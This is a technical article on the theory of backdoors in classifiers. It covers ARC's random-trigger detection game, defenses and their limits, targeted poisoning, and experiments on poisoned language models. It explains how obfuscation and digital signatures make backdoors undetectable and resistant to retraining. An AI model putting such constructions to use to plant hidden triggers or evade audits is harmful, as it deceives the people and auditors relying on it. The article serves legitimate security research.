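A simple test for the small difference that remains is to add up the squares of all the entries in A. Planted rows have almost no component in the direction of z, which lowers the expected sum by about m. If n is a million and m is 100, the sum is around 100 million and the backdoor lowers it by about 100, while chance alone moves it by about 14,000. The theorem implies that no other test can do much better.

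The proof that such collisions are hard to find without the key needs a cryptographic assumption. Because g preserves distances, anyone who finds two inputs with nearly equal outputs has also found a list of whole numbers that A sends almost to zero. An algorithm that found such lists efficiently for a random A could also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm solves these problems in the worst case. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption, usually in a form called learning with errors. If the assumption holds, the key gives closer collisions than any efficient algorithm can find without it, by a factor that grows exponentially with n/m. This limit applies only to efficient algorithms, because someone with unlimited time could try every possible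 key.

In small experiments with n = 100 and m between 10 and 30, the planted key reduced the length of Az to a few ten-billionths, while the best of three other algorithms reduced it only to between 0.03 and 0.13. But these keys were much stronger than those the theorem covers. At that strength, the honest and planted tables are no longer statistically close, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether an efficient test could tell them apart.

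The theorem implies that finding a key in a network does not show that someone planted it. Every backdoored network contains a key. If honest networks often had none, a brute-force search for keys would separate the two groups, and the theorem rules out any such test. So honest networks must almost always contain a key as well. A counting argument supports this. There are 2ⁿ inputs made of 0s and 1s, and the first layer compresses them all into m dimensions, so some two of them must land very close together. Adding the difference between those two to any other input barely changes the output.

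In this class, an honestly trained network also has a key, but its trainer doesn't know it, so "planted" describes only who holds the key. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a developer could use the key to prove that they trained a model. The developer would publish the key, z, and anyone could check that the network gives nearly the same output on z as on a list of zeros.

The 2022 constructions don't have this consequence, because they hide the backdoor only from efficient tests. The honest network may lack the backdoored network's hidden behavior, and a defender with unlimited time could tell the two apart.

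The definition in the random-trigger game fits this case badly. When two distributions are this close, one can pair backdoored networks with honest ones so that the networks in each pair are nearly always identical. If f and f* are the same function, they differ on no input, so there is no trigger under this definition, even though the holder of z can do something nobody else can.

### Harmful behavior that counts as clean

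The random-trigger definition also excludes every harmful exception that was in f from the start. If the bank's 417 rule came from honest training, an applicant who discovered the rule could do as much damage as one who bought the digits from the company. But in the game, the defender is right to accept that application. The game also doesn't test for deliberate use of the rule, because it pairs an honest function only with an input drawn from D.

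The definition doesn't depend on which answers are correct. Suppose f wrongly approves one application, and the random draw picks that application as x*. If the application has probability at most ε, the attacker may reply with a function that refuses it and changes nothing else. The defender then has to flag the refusal, even though it is correct.

Tao and colleagues instead define a backdoor by its effect, whether or not anyone planted it. In their definition, an accurate model has a backdoor vulnerability if some fixed change to the input makes it misclassify most members of a class, while a person would still classify them as before. This covers the natural 417 rule, but it requires a standard for the right answer. Tao and colleagues admit that a formula for human judgment is unrealistic, and in practice they replace it with a limit on how far the input may change. Christiano and colleagues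 need no such standard, which is why their theorem can apply to any class of functions. But a bank that relied on their defense would still need another way to catch mistakes its classifier learned without anyone planting them.

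## Where do the proofs that defense is possible use the random trigger?

Christiano and colleagues' main theorem puts the defender's best confidence at max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε)), and their proof gives explicit constants. Their detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, where d = VC(F) is the VC dimension, and their attack limits every strategy to a win probability of at most max(½, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2).

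The strategy predicts what the original function would have returned on the given input and rejects if the function it received returns something else. The proof uses the random trigger only once, to show that this prediction is usually right.

### Learning plus voting

Suppose the bank's classifier approves an application when each of five numbers, such as the applicant's income and the requested amount, lies within a given range. Each such classifier is a function that returns 1 inside a five-dimensional box and 0 outside it. The class of these functions has VC dimension 10. Suppose also that the attacker may alter one ordinary application in ten thousand, so ε = 0.0001.

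The defender receives f′ and x′, and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw m − 1 random inputs from D and label them with f′. Here m is the smallest whole number above 1/(5ε), which is 2,001, so the defender draws 2,000 samples.
2. Predict the label of x′ from these samples alone. For boxes, the defender can find the smallest box that contains every approved sample, and predict 1 if x′ lies inside it.
3. Repeat this r times with fresh samples, say 3,000 times.
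4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′). Otherwise accept.

Each prediction is a guess at f(x′), even if f* supplied the labels. f and f* differ on at most one ordinary input in ten thousand, so a batch of 2,000 samples usually contains no input where they differ. The labels are then the same ones f would have given, and a good prediction matches f(x*). Since f* returns the opposite on x*, the defender rejects. If f′ is the original function, a good prediction matches f′(x′) and the defender accepts.

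ARC calls this strategy "distillation plus ensembling." Distillation means training a new model on an old model's outputs, and ensembling means combining the answers of several models.

Using more samples per prediction makes each prediction more accurate but raises the chance that one of the samples is an altered input. With 20,000 samples instead of 2,000, that chance could reach 86%.

### Contaminated samples and wrong predictions

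When the defender receives f*, a vote can go wrong because its batch of samples is contaminated, meaning that f and f* differ on at least one of them. The two differ on any given sample with probability at most ε, so a batch of m − 1 samples is contaminated with probability at most (m − 1)ε, or 20% here. This bound holds no matter who picks x*, because the defender draws the samples independently after the attacker has chosen f*.

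A vote can also be wrong when the batch is clean, because the learner can mispredict f(x*) even from f's own labels. With a suitable learner, this happens with probability at most d/m, or about 0.5% here. But this bound holds only if x* is drawn from D independently of f.

Voting removes nearly all the risk from contamination. If each of r independent batches has at most a 20% chance of contamination, the probability that at least a quarter of them are contaminated is no more than e^(−r/200), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for independent events. For 3,000 batches, this is below one in a million.

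Voting protects much less against mispredictions, because every vote concerns the same x*. If x* is hard to predict, most of the votes may be wrong at once. The proof therefore uses Markov's inequality, which doesn't require the votes to be independent. If 0.5% of votes are mispredictions on average, then at least a quarter of the votes are mispredictions in at most 2% of rounds.

For half the votes to be wrong, at least a quarter must be contaminated or at least a quarter must be mispredictions. The defender therefore misses a backdoor at most about 2% of the time. In the clean case no votes are contaminated, and Markov's inequality limits false alarms to 1%. The coin selects each case half the time, so the defender wins with probability at least 98.5%.

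Suppose instead that the attacker chooses the trigger, and the company wants the bank to refuse one particular applicant, x*. The company picks f so that x* requests just under the upper limit, then makes f* by lowering that limit to just below the requested amount. Few ordinary applications fall between the two limits, so f* is ε-valid. Every sample that f* approves requests less than x* does, so the smallest box around the approved samples never contains x*. All 3,000 predictions are therefore refusals, f* also refuses x*, and the defender accepts. A random x* would fall inside the box that f approves, and this close to one of its ten sides, with probability at most 10ε, or 0.1%.

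This proof depends on the order of moves in the published game. The attacker can see x* before choosing f* without making a misprediction more likely, because whether the learner mispredicts f(x*) from f's labels depends on f, x* and the samples, but not on f*. But an attacker who sees x* before choosing f can give f an exception at x*, as in the attack on indicator functions.

The defense relies on the trigger being random when the defender infers f(x*) from other inputs, because this inference is reliable only on average over D. The defender has to infer f(x*) because a batch without x* contains no direct evidence about it. ARC describes the defense as using resampling to avoid the randomly chosen trigger, but small batches of samples would avoid a rare trigger just as well if the attacker had picked it.

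A chosen trigger can defeat this strategy even when another strategy would work. With threshold functions, for example, a trigger right next to the cut-off usually falls in the gap between the nearest samples, where the learner has to guess, but the disagreement-region rule still detects it.

### Why a random input is predictable

The bound d/m comes from a method that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, explains the method through a guessing game. An adversary picks m points and labels them with some function in the class. A random draw then hides one label, and the learner must predict it from the others. The adversary supplies both the training data and the test point but "cannot control which is which."

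For boxes in five dimensions, the learner again uses the smallest box around the points labeled 1. At most ten of those points determine the box, one for each side. Hiding the label of any other point leaves the box unchanged, so the learner fills in the right label. The learner therefore fails with probability at most 10/m. Dughmi gives an arrangement of points where a learner that picks an arbitrary box consistent with the labels can be wrong whichever label is hidden, so it matters that the learner picks the smallest box.

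For an arbitrary class, the method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth uses a "one-inclusion graph":

- List every way that functions in the class can label the m points, and join two labelings with an edge if they differ on exactly one point.
- Choose a direction for every edge in advance.
- When one label is missing, at most two labelings fit the rest. If there are two, an edge joins them, and the learner answers according to the labeling that the edge points to.

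The learner makes a mistake only when the edge points away from the true labeling. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that one can always choose the directions so that at most d edges point away from each labeling. So at most d of the m points lead to a mistake.

In the backdoor defense, the m points are x* and the m − 1 samples. If all of them come independently from D, x* is equally likely to be any of the m points, so the learner fails on it with probability at most d/m. An attacker who chooses x* may be able to always pick a point where the learner fails, as the company did with the applicant just under the limit.

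The d/m bound applies to the error averaged over samples as well as test inputs, and the error from an unlucky batch can be far higher. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) show this in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* for functions that return 1 on at most one input, with D uniform over 2n inputs. They direct the edges so that at least one in 2n + 1 of the possible batches of n distinct samples gives an error rate of ½. With 2,000 samples, that is at least one batch in 4,001. Voting protects the defender from bad batches because each vote uses a new batch, but every vote uses the same x*.

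### The best any defender can do

The matching attack starts with d inputs that F shatters. Assuming (d − 1)ε is at most 1, the attacker gives probability ε to each of d − 1 of them and the remaining probability to the last one, s. The attacker then picks f at random from a set of functions in F that return 0 on s, with one function for each possible labeling of the other d − 1 inputs.

If x* is one of the d − 1 rare inputs, the attacker flips its label and keeps the other labels the same. F contains a function that does this because of shattering. A random labeling with one label flipped is still a random labeling, so the pair (f*, x*) has the same distribution as (f, x) and the defender can only guess. If x* is s, the attacker has no valid move. The defender therefore loses at least (d − 1)ε/2 of the time.

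For the bank's boxes this comes to 0.045%, while learning plus voting guarantees a loss rate of at most 1.5%. The best possible defense has a loss rate between the two. An attacker who can choose the trigger can still draw it from D, so the 0.045% limit also applies to the chosen-trigger game.

### Efficient learning gives efficient defense

The general one-inclusion method takes exponential time because it searches over ways of directing the edges. Christiano and colleagues show that any efficient PAC learner can replace it. To win with probability at least 1 − δ, the defender sets both the learner's error rate and its failure rate to δ/12, so that each prediction on a random input is wrong with probability at most δ/6. Just over 200·ln(1/δ) votes are then enough, or 922 for δ = 1%. The attacker's allowance ε must be small enough that the learner's samples are rarely contaminated, so the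 definition of "efficiently defendable" requires ε to be below 1/p for some polynomial p in n and 1/δ. Under this condition, every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The proof still needs a random trigger, because a PAC learner may be wrong on a small fraction of D and an attacker could pick x* from that fraction.

### Sampling from nearby functions

Christiano and colleagues also give a defense that doesn't learn from samples. The defender draws a random function h from F, favoring functions close to f′, and rejects if h(x′) differs from f′(x′).

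Let |h − f′| be the probability that h and f′ differ on a random input from D. The defender starts with a prior P, which is a probability distribution over F, and draws h with probability

Q_f′(h) ∝ P(h) · exp(−m·|h − f′|).

This is called a Boltzmann distribution, after the similar formula in physics where probability falls exponentially with energy. Here m now controls how tightly the draw concentrates around f′. If m is too large, h copies f′ along with any backdoor, but if m is too small, h may have little in common with f. Christiano and colleagues set m = 1/ε.

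Christiano and colleagues first show that drawing from around f* is similar to drawing from around f. Since f and f* differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, no function is more than exp(2mε) times as likely under Q_f* as under Q_f. With m = 1/ε, this factor is e², or about 7.4. So if a draw from around f mislabels x* with probability 1%, a draw from around f* does so with probability at most 7.4%. They stress that this holds even for an input the attacker chooses.

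The remaining step, which uses the random trigger, is to bound the probability that a function h drawn from around f mislabels x*. If x* is sampled from D, this probability is the average distance between h and f, which is small for a well-chosen prior. If f differs from most of its neighbors on one rare input, that input hardly affects the average, but an attacker can choose it as x*. For example, with a uniform prior over single-point indicators, nearly every function close to 1_a returns 0 on a.

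For suitable priors, the defender wins with probability at least 1 − O(dε·log(1/(dε))). This error bound is larger than the one for voting by a logarithmic factor, which is about 7 for the bank's boxes, ignoring constants. Christiano and colleagues prove that this way of bounding the error can't avoid the extra factor.

They still consider the approach more promising for real backdoors. It needs only one draw, and a defender might approximate that draw by adding random noise to a network's weights instead of training a new network. They also hope it could detect harmful exceptions that were already in f. The defender can test whether the sampled functions are accurate in a particular case by comparing them with f′ on random inputs. But this test also averages over D, so it could miss a single input that the attacker chose.

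### Deep leaves in decision trees

For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues give a defense that uses no samples and takes only as long as evaluating the tree once. It assumes D is uniform. The defender follows x′ down the tree f′, counts how many different bits the tree reads, and rejects x′ if there are too many.

If trees can have up to 1,000 leaves and the defender wants to win 99% of the time, the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more. The guarantee holds for ε below one in ten billion.

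The proof compares the depth a of the leaf that x* reaches in f with the depth b of the leaf it reaches in f*. As with the five-bit trees earlier, f and f* also differ on every input that matches x* on the bits the two trees read to reach those leaves. These inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs, and ε-validity requires this fraction to be at most ε, so a + b is at least 34 no matter who chose x*.

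A random x* is unlikely to reach a deep leaf of f. Each leaf at depth 17 or more receives at most one input in 131,072, and f has at most 1,000 leaves, so together they receive less than 1% of inputs. In the remaining rounds, more than 99% of them, a is at most 16, so b is at least 18 and the defender rejects f*. In the clean case, the random input is just as unlikely to reach a deep leaf, so the defender nearly always accepts.

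An attacker who chooses the trigger can put the deep leaf in f and prune it to make f*. Suppose the inputs have 40 bits, and f returns 1 only on the input z, which it identifies by checking all 40 bits. The attacker sets x* = z and replaces f with f*, a single leaf labeled 0. The depths still add up to 40, but all of that depth is in f, which the defender never sees. In f*, x* reaches a leaf at depth 0, so the defender accepts.

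### Targeted data poisoning

Learning plus voting is closely modeled on a proof about poisoned training data in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022). The attacker in that paper sees the training set and one test input x, then replaces up to a fraction η of the training examples to make the learner mislabel x. The attacker doesn't choose x, which is drawn at random from D. If some function in the class labels D perfectly, the lowest error rate a learner can guarantee is Θ(dη), the same form as in the backdoor game.

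The learner splits n training examples into about 7ηn blocks, trains a one-inclusion learner on each, and takes a majority vote. With 100,000 examples and η = 0.0001, there are 70 blocks and the attacker can replace ten examples. Each replacement affects one block, so at most 10 of the 70 votes change. This holds for every x, including one the attacker picked. The rest of the proof averages over x drawn from D to bound how often the votes would have been wrong without the replacements. The final error rate is at most 42ηd, where d is the VC dimension of the class, or 4.2% in this example if d = 10.

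The learner can also report how many replacements it can tolerate without changing its answer. If 50 blocks vote 1 and 20 vote 0, for example, that number is 14. This certificate also holds for an input that the attacker chose, but it does not guarantee that the answer is correct. The learner of Balcan and colleagues certifies that its answers are correct, but it has to decline to answer on some inputs.

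Hanneke and colleagues show that no learner can do much better. Their proof uses test inputs so rare that the attacker can often relabel every copy of the test input x in the training set. The remaining examples give no information about x's label, so the learner can't recover it. The same limit applies to randomized learners, even if the attacker can't see their random choices. A deterministic learner already achieves the best rate up to a constant, so randomizing the learner helps little here.

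### Noisy labels and randomized learners

Randomness matters when no function in the class labels the data perfectly, for instance because the labels are noisy. Let OPT be the lowest error rate of any function in the class. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can push any deterministic learner's error to about 2·OPT or more. They left open whether a randomized learner could do better.

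Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) answered this question in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* and used coin tosses to build intuition. Suppose there is only one input, and its label is a nearly fair coin toss, so OPT is close to ½. A deterministic learner predicts heads or tails from the training tosses, and a slight change in those tosses can switch its prediction. The attacker can choose a coin bias near such a switching point before any tosses. After seeing the training tosses and the test toss, it needs to alter only about √n of the n training tosses to make the prediction wrong. In the worst case, the learner is wrong nearly every time.

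A randomized learner can instead take the majority of a random subsample of about 1/η tosses. With η = 0.0001, the subsample has about 10,000 tosses. On average about one of them is poisoned, but flipping the majority typically requires changing around 100. The error exceeds OPT by only about √η, or 1%, ignoring constants.

For larger classes, Chornomaz and colleagues use a learner that draws a function h at random with probability proportional to exp(−t × h's training error), where t is a fixed number. This learner resembles the Boltzmann defense and is stable for the same reason. Poisoning a fraction η of the examples changes each function's training error by at most η, so the probabilities change only slightly for every x. They proved that the best achievable excess over OPT is √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. The constants in their upper bound are so large that the bound falls below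 100% only when dη is less than about four in a million.

This rate holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random bits before poisoning the data. To achieve this, the learner draws one random number r between 0 and 1, computes the probability p that the original randomized learner would answer 1 on x, and answers 1 if r is at most p. If the correct answer is 1, the attacker should make p as low as possible whatever r is, so seeing r gives it no advantage. Here too, the attacker has to fix D before the learner draws r, because otherwise it would in effect face a deterministic learner.

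### Relearning the trigger rule

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, uses learning to recover the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Suppose an attacker plants this rule only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If the backdoor works, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labeled examples of triggers and non-triggers can learn it too by running the same procedure.

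Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of rule that depend on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together. When learning the rule amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The theorem requires the attacker's training inputs and the defender's examples to come from the same distribution D, which is also used to measure success. The attacker may choose D with the rule in mind. But the recovered rule only has to be right on most inputs from D, so it may miss a particular trigger the attacker picks. The defender also needs examples of triggers to learn from, and Kaneko notes that white-box access alone doesn't provide a representative set.

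## Does a random trigger help a defender with limited computing time?

Learning plus voting must learn the class, and the general method for doing so takes exponential time. If the defender's running time may grow only polynomially with n, the length of the input, some classes become impossible to defend, even against random triggers. Christiano and colleagues proved this for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. ARC notes that such circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks.

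Under two cryptographic assumptions, every polynomial-time defender wins the random-trigger game with probability at most ½ plus a negligible amount, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse polynomial. The attacker achieves this while changing the answer on a single input. When D is uniform, this requires ε = 1/2ⁿ, the smallest value that allows any backdoor, so making ε smaller can't help the defender.

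The two assumptions are that one-way functions exist and that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them.

### Pseudorandom functions and punctured keys

A pseudorandom function has a short secret key, K, and its outputs look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know K. Let C_K be a circuit with K built in that computes such a function and returns one bit. Someone without the key could study the outputs on thousands of inputs and still predict the next one only negligibly better than by guessing.

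For some pseudorandom functions, the holder of K can also make a "punctured" key, which computes C_K correctly on every input except one, x*. To someone who has only the punctured key, C_K(x*) still looks like a coin toss.

A construction that Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published in 1986 makes this possible. It uses a generator that turns one random-looking seed into two, a left one and a right one. K is the seed at the top of a binary tree, and the generator produces the two seeds below each branch point. The function's output on the input 101 is the first bit of the seed reached by going right, left, right from the top.

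Puncturing the key at 101 replaces K with three seeds from lower in the tree, the ones at 0, 11 and 100. They lead to all seven other inputs, but nobody can efficiently work back up the tree from them to reach 101. For 128-bit inputs, a punctured key consists of 128 seeds.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The attacker also has to hide how the backdoored function works. An ideal obfuscator would rewrite a program so that its code revealed nothing more than people could learn by trying inputs and seeing the outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Vitalik Buterin explains in *Obfuscation* (2026) that code always reveals something more, because people can use it in ways they can't use outputs alone, such as running the program on its own code.

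Cryptographers turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025) defines an iO obfuscator as one that runs in polynomial time and leaves a circuit's behavior unchanged. In addition, if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, efficient tests must be unable to tell their obfuscated versions apart.

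For example, one circuit might compute (a + b)² by adding and then squaring, and another might compute a² + 2ab + b². If the programmer pads the smaller circuit to the size of the larger one and obfuscates both, nobody can efficiently tell which is which.

This guarantee doesn't cover two circuits that differ on even one input. A backdoored circuit differs from the clean one on the trigger input, so the attacker also needs the pseudorandom function.

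### The attack

The attacker plays the random-trigger game as follows:

1. Take D to be uniform, draw a key K at random, and let f be the obfuscated version of C_K.
2. Wait for the random draw of x*.
3. Puncture K at x*, and compute b = C_K(x*) using the full key. Write a circuit that returns 1 − b on x* and uses the punctured key on every other input. Obfuscate this circuit to get f*.

The functions f and f* differ only on x*. The attacker pads C_K beforehand so that all the circuits in the argument have the same size.

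A bank would have no use for this f, which approves half of all applications at random. The theorem needs only one bad function in the class, but an attacker could put the same trick inside a sensible classifier. Suppose the classifier applies sound rules to 90% of applications and decides the borderline 10% by a pseudorandom lottery. The attack then works whenever x* is borderline, so no efficient defender can win more than about 95% of the time.

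### Why the defender can't tell the difference

The defender has to distinguish (f, x) from (f*, x*). The proof goes from one pair to the other through an intermediate function, g, which the attacker never uses. The function g is made in the same way as f*, except that it returns the correct answer, b, on x*, so it behaves exactly like f.

| Change | Why no efficient test notices |
|---|---|
| (f, x) to (f, x*) | Both inputs are random draws from D, independent of f, so the two pairs have the same distribution |
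| (f, x*) to (g, x*) | f and g are obfuscations of equally large circuits with the same behavior |
| (g, x*) to (f*, x*) | The punctured key doesn't reveal whether the correct answer on x* is 0 or 1 |

No efficient test can detect the change from g to f*. If one could, someone with only x* and the punctured key could use it to find b more often than by guessing. They would guess a bit, obfuscate the circuit that returns this bit on x*, and run the test on it. If the test outputs "g", they would keep their guess, and otherwise they would switch to the other bit. If the test outputs "g" 60% of the time for g and 50% of the time for f*, this method finds b 55% of the time, which contradicts the requirement that b should look random to someone with only the punctured key.

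This argument needs an efficient obfuscator, even though the attacker in the game has unlimited time. The attacker could obfuscate perfectly by listing all circuits in a fixed order and replacing a circuit with the first one on the list that behaves the same way. But the person trying to find b would have to run the same search, and a method that slow wouldn't contradict the security of the punctured key.

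The attacker could skip the puncturing, which is needed only for the proof. A circuit that contains the full key and flips the answer on x* behaves exactly like the one with the punctured key, so with suitable padding, their obfuscated versions are also indistinguishable.

The defender's labeled samples don't help either, because D is uniform and the defender could already generate random inputs and run the function on them. Any efficient defender therefore accepts the backdoored pair almost exactly as often as the clean one and wins about half the time.

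### Does the random draw help the attacker?

The change from (f, x) to (f, x*) is the only one that needs no cryptography, and it works because x* is random. If the attacker always used the all-zeros string as the trigger, a defender could reject that string and accept everything else. In this proof, the random draw helps the attacker because it makes the trigger look like any other input.

The random draw still forces the attacker to make f* depend on x*, and the code the defender receives contains that dependence, but an efficient defender can't find it.

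Christiano and colleagues proved the theorem for random triggers. It carries over to the chosen-trigger game, because an attacker who may choose x* can always draw it from D. But it adds little there, because once ε is at least 2/2ⁿ, the attack with indicator functions already limits even a defender with unlimited time to a ½ chance of winning.

### A defender with more time or with the key

Polynomial-size circuits are defendable if the defender has unlimited time, because their VC dimension is only polynomial. If every circuit can be described in R bits, the class has at most 2^R members. Shattering d inputs requires 2^d different functions, so the VC dimension is at most R.

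For 128-bit inputs and descriptions of a billion bits, a defender who uses learning plus voting would lose less than once in 10²⁸ rounds against an attacker who changes a single input. But each vote would use about 7 × 10³⁷ samples.

A faster learner can't do this job. If it sees only a polynomial number of outputs of C_K, it can't predict C_K(x*) better than a coin toss. Its votes therefore give the defender no useful information, even though the samples are almost certainly uncontaminated and the trigger is random, as the earlier proof requires. More generally, every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable, so the theorem implies that polynomial-size circuits aren't efficiently PAC learnable under the same assumptions.

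As ARC points out, knowing the secret key K would make the defender's task easy. The defender could compute C_K(x′) and reject if it differs from f′(x′), which would win every round against the attack above. The punctured key wouldn't be enough, since it can't be used to compute C_K(x*).

### How secure is obfuscation?

Few cryptographers doubt that one-way functions exist, but the existence of iO is a much stronger assumption. For years, every proposed construction relied on heuristics or newly invented assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, built iO from four assumptions already studied for other purposes. According to Hsieh and colleagues, later work reduced the number to three. The three assumptions concern bilinear maps (an algebraic tool from elliptic curves), noisy linear equations, and very simple pseudorandom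 generators.

A large quantum computer could break the assumption about bilinear maps, so the theorem has weaker support if the defender has one. Researchers have tried to replace bilinear maps with lattice problems, which quantum computers aren't known to solve efficiently in general. Most of these proposals assume that learning with errors stays hard even for someone who has certain hints about the solution.

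Hsieh and colleagues list attacks or counterexamples for every earlier assumption of this kind that they examined, and propose a new one designed to avoid those weaknesses. In *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE*, Agrawal, Modi and colleagues present further attacks on one family of these assumptions, including versions that people had considered safe.

The backdoor attack only has to obfuscate pseudorandom functions and close variants of them, but this may be nearly as hard as obfuscating every circuit. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) proved that a form of iO for pseudorandom functions, combined with a strong version of learning with errors, gives iO for all circuits.

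AI systems have made progress against some lattice problems. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum attack on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularities that make encryption faster. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) notes that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream systems of either type. The three assumptions behind the best-supported constructions of iO aren't about lattices, so this attack doesn't directly affect them.

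However, Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that AI companies have also privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. She doesn't name the systems, so it's too early to assume that bilinear maps are unaffected.

If every construction of iO turned out to be insecure, the theorem's conclusion would have no known proof, but it could still be true. ARC suggests that the attack might work without iO, using a "private" puncturable pseudorandom function, whose punctured key also hides which input it can't evaluate.

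These constructions are also far too slow to use. Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) estimates that running one of the mainstream constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. A newer design called diamond iO is much faster, but it is still infeasible and relies on less tested assumptions. "Efficient" in the theorem means polynomial time, which can still be enormous. No outside company could sell the bank such a classifier today. But if the assumptions hold, no fast defense works for every circuit.

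### Shallow circuits

Small decision trees have a fast defense when D is uniform, but general circuits have none under these assumptions. Christiano and colleagues ask whether there is a fast defense for circuits of logarithmic depth, in which the longest path from an input to the output grows only like the logarithm of n. These circuits compute the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas. The question appears to be open as of December 2026.

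The obfuscation proof doesn't settle the question for a class of shallow circuits, because f and f* must both belong to the class, and an obfuscator given a shallow circuit may return a much deeper one.

Known results about learning don't answer this question either. Logarithmic-depth circuits aren't efficiently PAC learnable if computing discrete cube roots, a problem related to RSA encryption, is hard. But a class can be hard to learn and still easy to defend, as Christiano and colleagues show with a class built from 2ⁿ completely random functions. Each member follows one of these functions except on one input, which its description openly lists.

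A learner can't efficiently predict a random function from samples, but the defender only has to check whether x′ is the listed input. Switching to a different random function would change about half of all answers and violate ε-validity, so the attacker has to keep the same function and list x* as the exception. This example is artificial because storing that many random functions takes exponential space. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the random ones.

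For formulas, a defender might check each gate for a combination of input values that x′ produces but random inputs rarely do. Thomas Read found an example that defeats this check. In it, f takes 20-bit inputs and returns 1 when the last two bits are both 1. f* also returns 1 when the first 19 bits are all 1, so the two functions differ only on the string of nineteen 1s followed by a 0.

The obvious formula for f* contains a part that outputs 1 only if the first 19 bits are all 1. This happens on one random input in 524,288, so the trigger would stand out. But Read wrote f* as an equivalent formula in which every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender could rewrite a formula before examining its gates, but don't give a method.

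## What do backdoors built from digital signatures show?

In the obfuscation attack, the attacker has to know the trigger before building the backdoored function, and the backdoor works only on that input. The outside company in the loan example would want to deliver one classifier to the bank and afterwards be able to turn any customer's application into a trigger by changing a few digits. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to use digital signatures to add such a backdoor to any classifier.

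### Digital signatures

A digital signature shows who approved a message. The signer generates a secret signing key and a public verification key, then computes the signature, a string of bits that depends on both the signing key and the message. Anyone with the verification key can check whether a signature is valid for a given message, but that key doesn't help them produce one.

The signature scheme must ensure that an efficient forger who can request signatures on many messages of their choice has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair they haven't already seen. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, so they don't need indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

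### The signature backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues split each input into a message w, a single bit y, and a string σ that has the length of a signature. The attacker starts with any classifier f, generates a pair of keys, and builds

f*(w, y, σ) = y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and f(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The signing key is the backdoor key. In the loan example, w could be the main content of the application, while y and σ occupy the last digits of various amounts. To get an approval, the company sets y to 1, signs (w, 1), and writes the signature into those digits. If signatures are 512 bits long, this changes at most 513 bits of the application.

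A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test with black-box access can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honest one with more than negligible advantage. Backdoors built from signatures meet this definition because f and f* give the same answers until the test submits an input with a valid signature. A test that did so with more than negligible probability could forge signatures, which the security of the signature scheme rules out.

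The same argument works if the bank has the full description of f*, including every weight of the network. The description contains the verification key, but signatures are designed to be secure against forgers who know that key. So no efficient search can find an input on which f and f* differ.

This doesn't make the backdoor white-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that someone with the model may be able to work out that it has a backdoor. An auditor who finds a signature verifier inside a loan classifier has good reason to reject the classifier, but couldn't produce any application that the backdoor would approve.

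In most natural versions, the backdoor also survives if the bank trains the classifier further. The bank's examples contain no valid signatures, so the verifier returns "invalid" on all of them. On these examples, small changes to the verifier's weights don't affect the classifier's errors, so training doesn't change those weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can protect any network from gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts each weight according to the effect of a small change in it. The attacker combines three copies of the network with a majority vote. Changing one weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

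### Non-replicability

If the company sells an approval to one customer, that customer might try to work out how it was made and sell approvals to others. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggers doesn't help anyone who lacks the key make new ones.

The formal definition of non-replicability compares two observers who both have f*. Only the first can ask the company to turn inputs of the observer's choice into triggers. Each tries to find a pair of nearby inputs that get different answers from f*, and the first may not reuse a trigger the company supplied. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient method the first observer might use, the second has an efficient method that succeeds almost as often. The definition has to be comparative because f may have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find.

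In the proof, the second observer imitates the company. It generates new signing and verification keys, puts the verification key into f*, and runs the first observer's method on the result, providing whatever signatures the method needs. Any new pair that the method finds can't involve a freshly forged signature, so it must exploit a weakness that f already had. The pair therefore also works against the real f*, and the second observer has found it without seeing any of the company's triggers.

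### Why the random-trigger game excludes this attack

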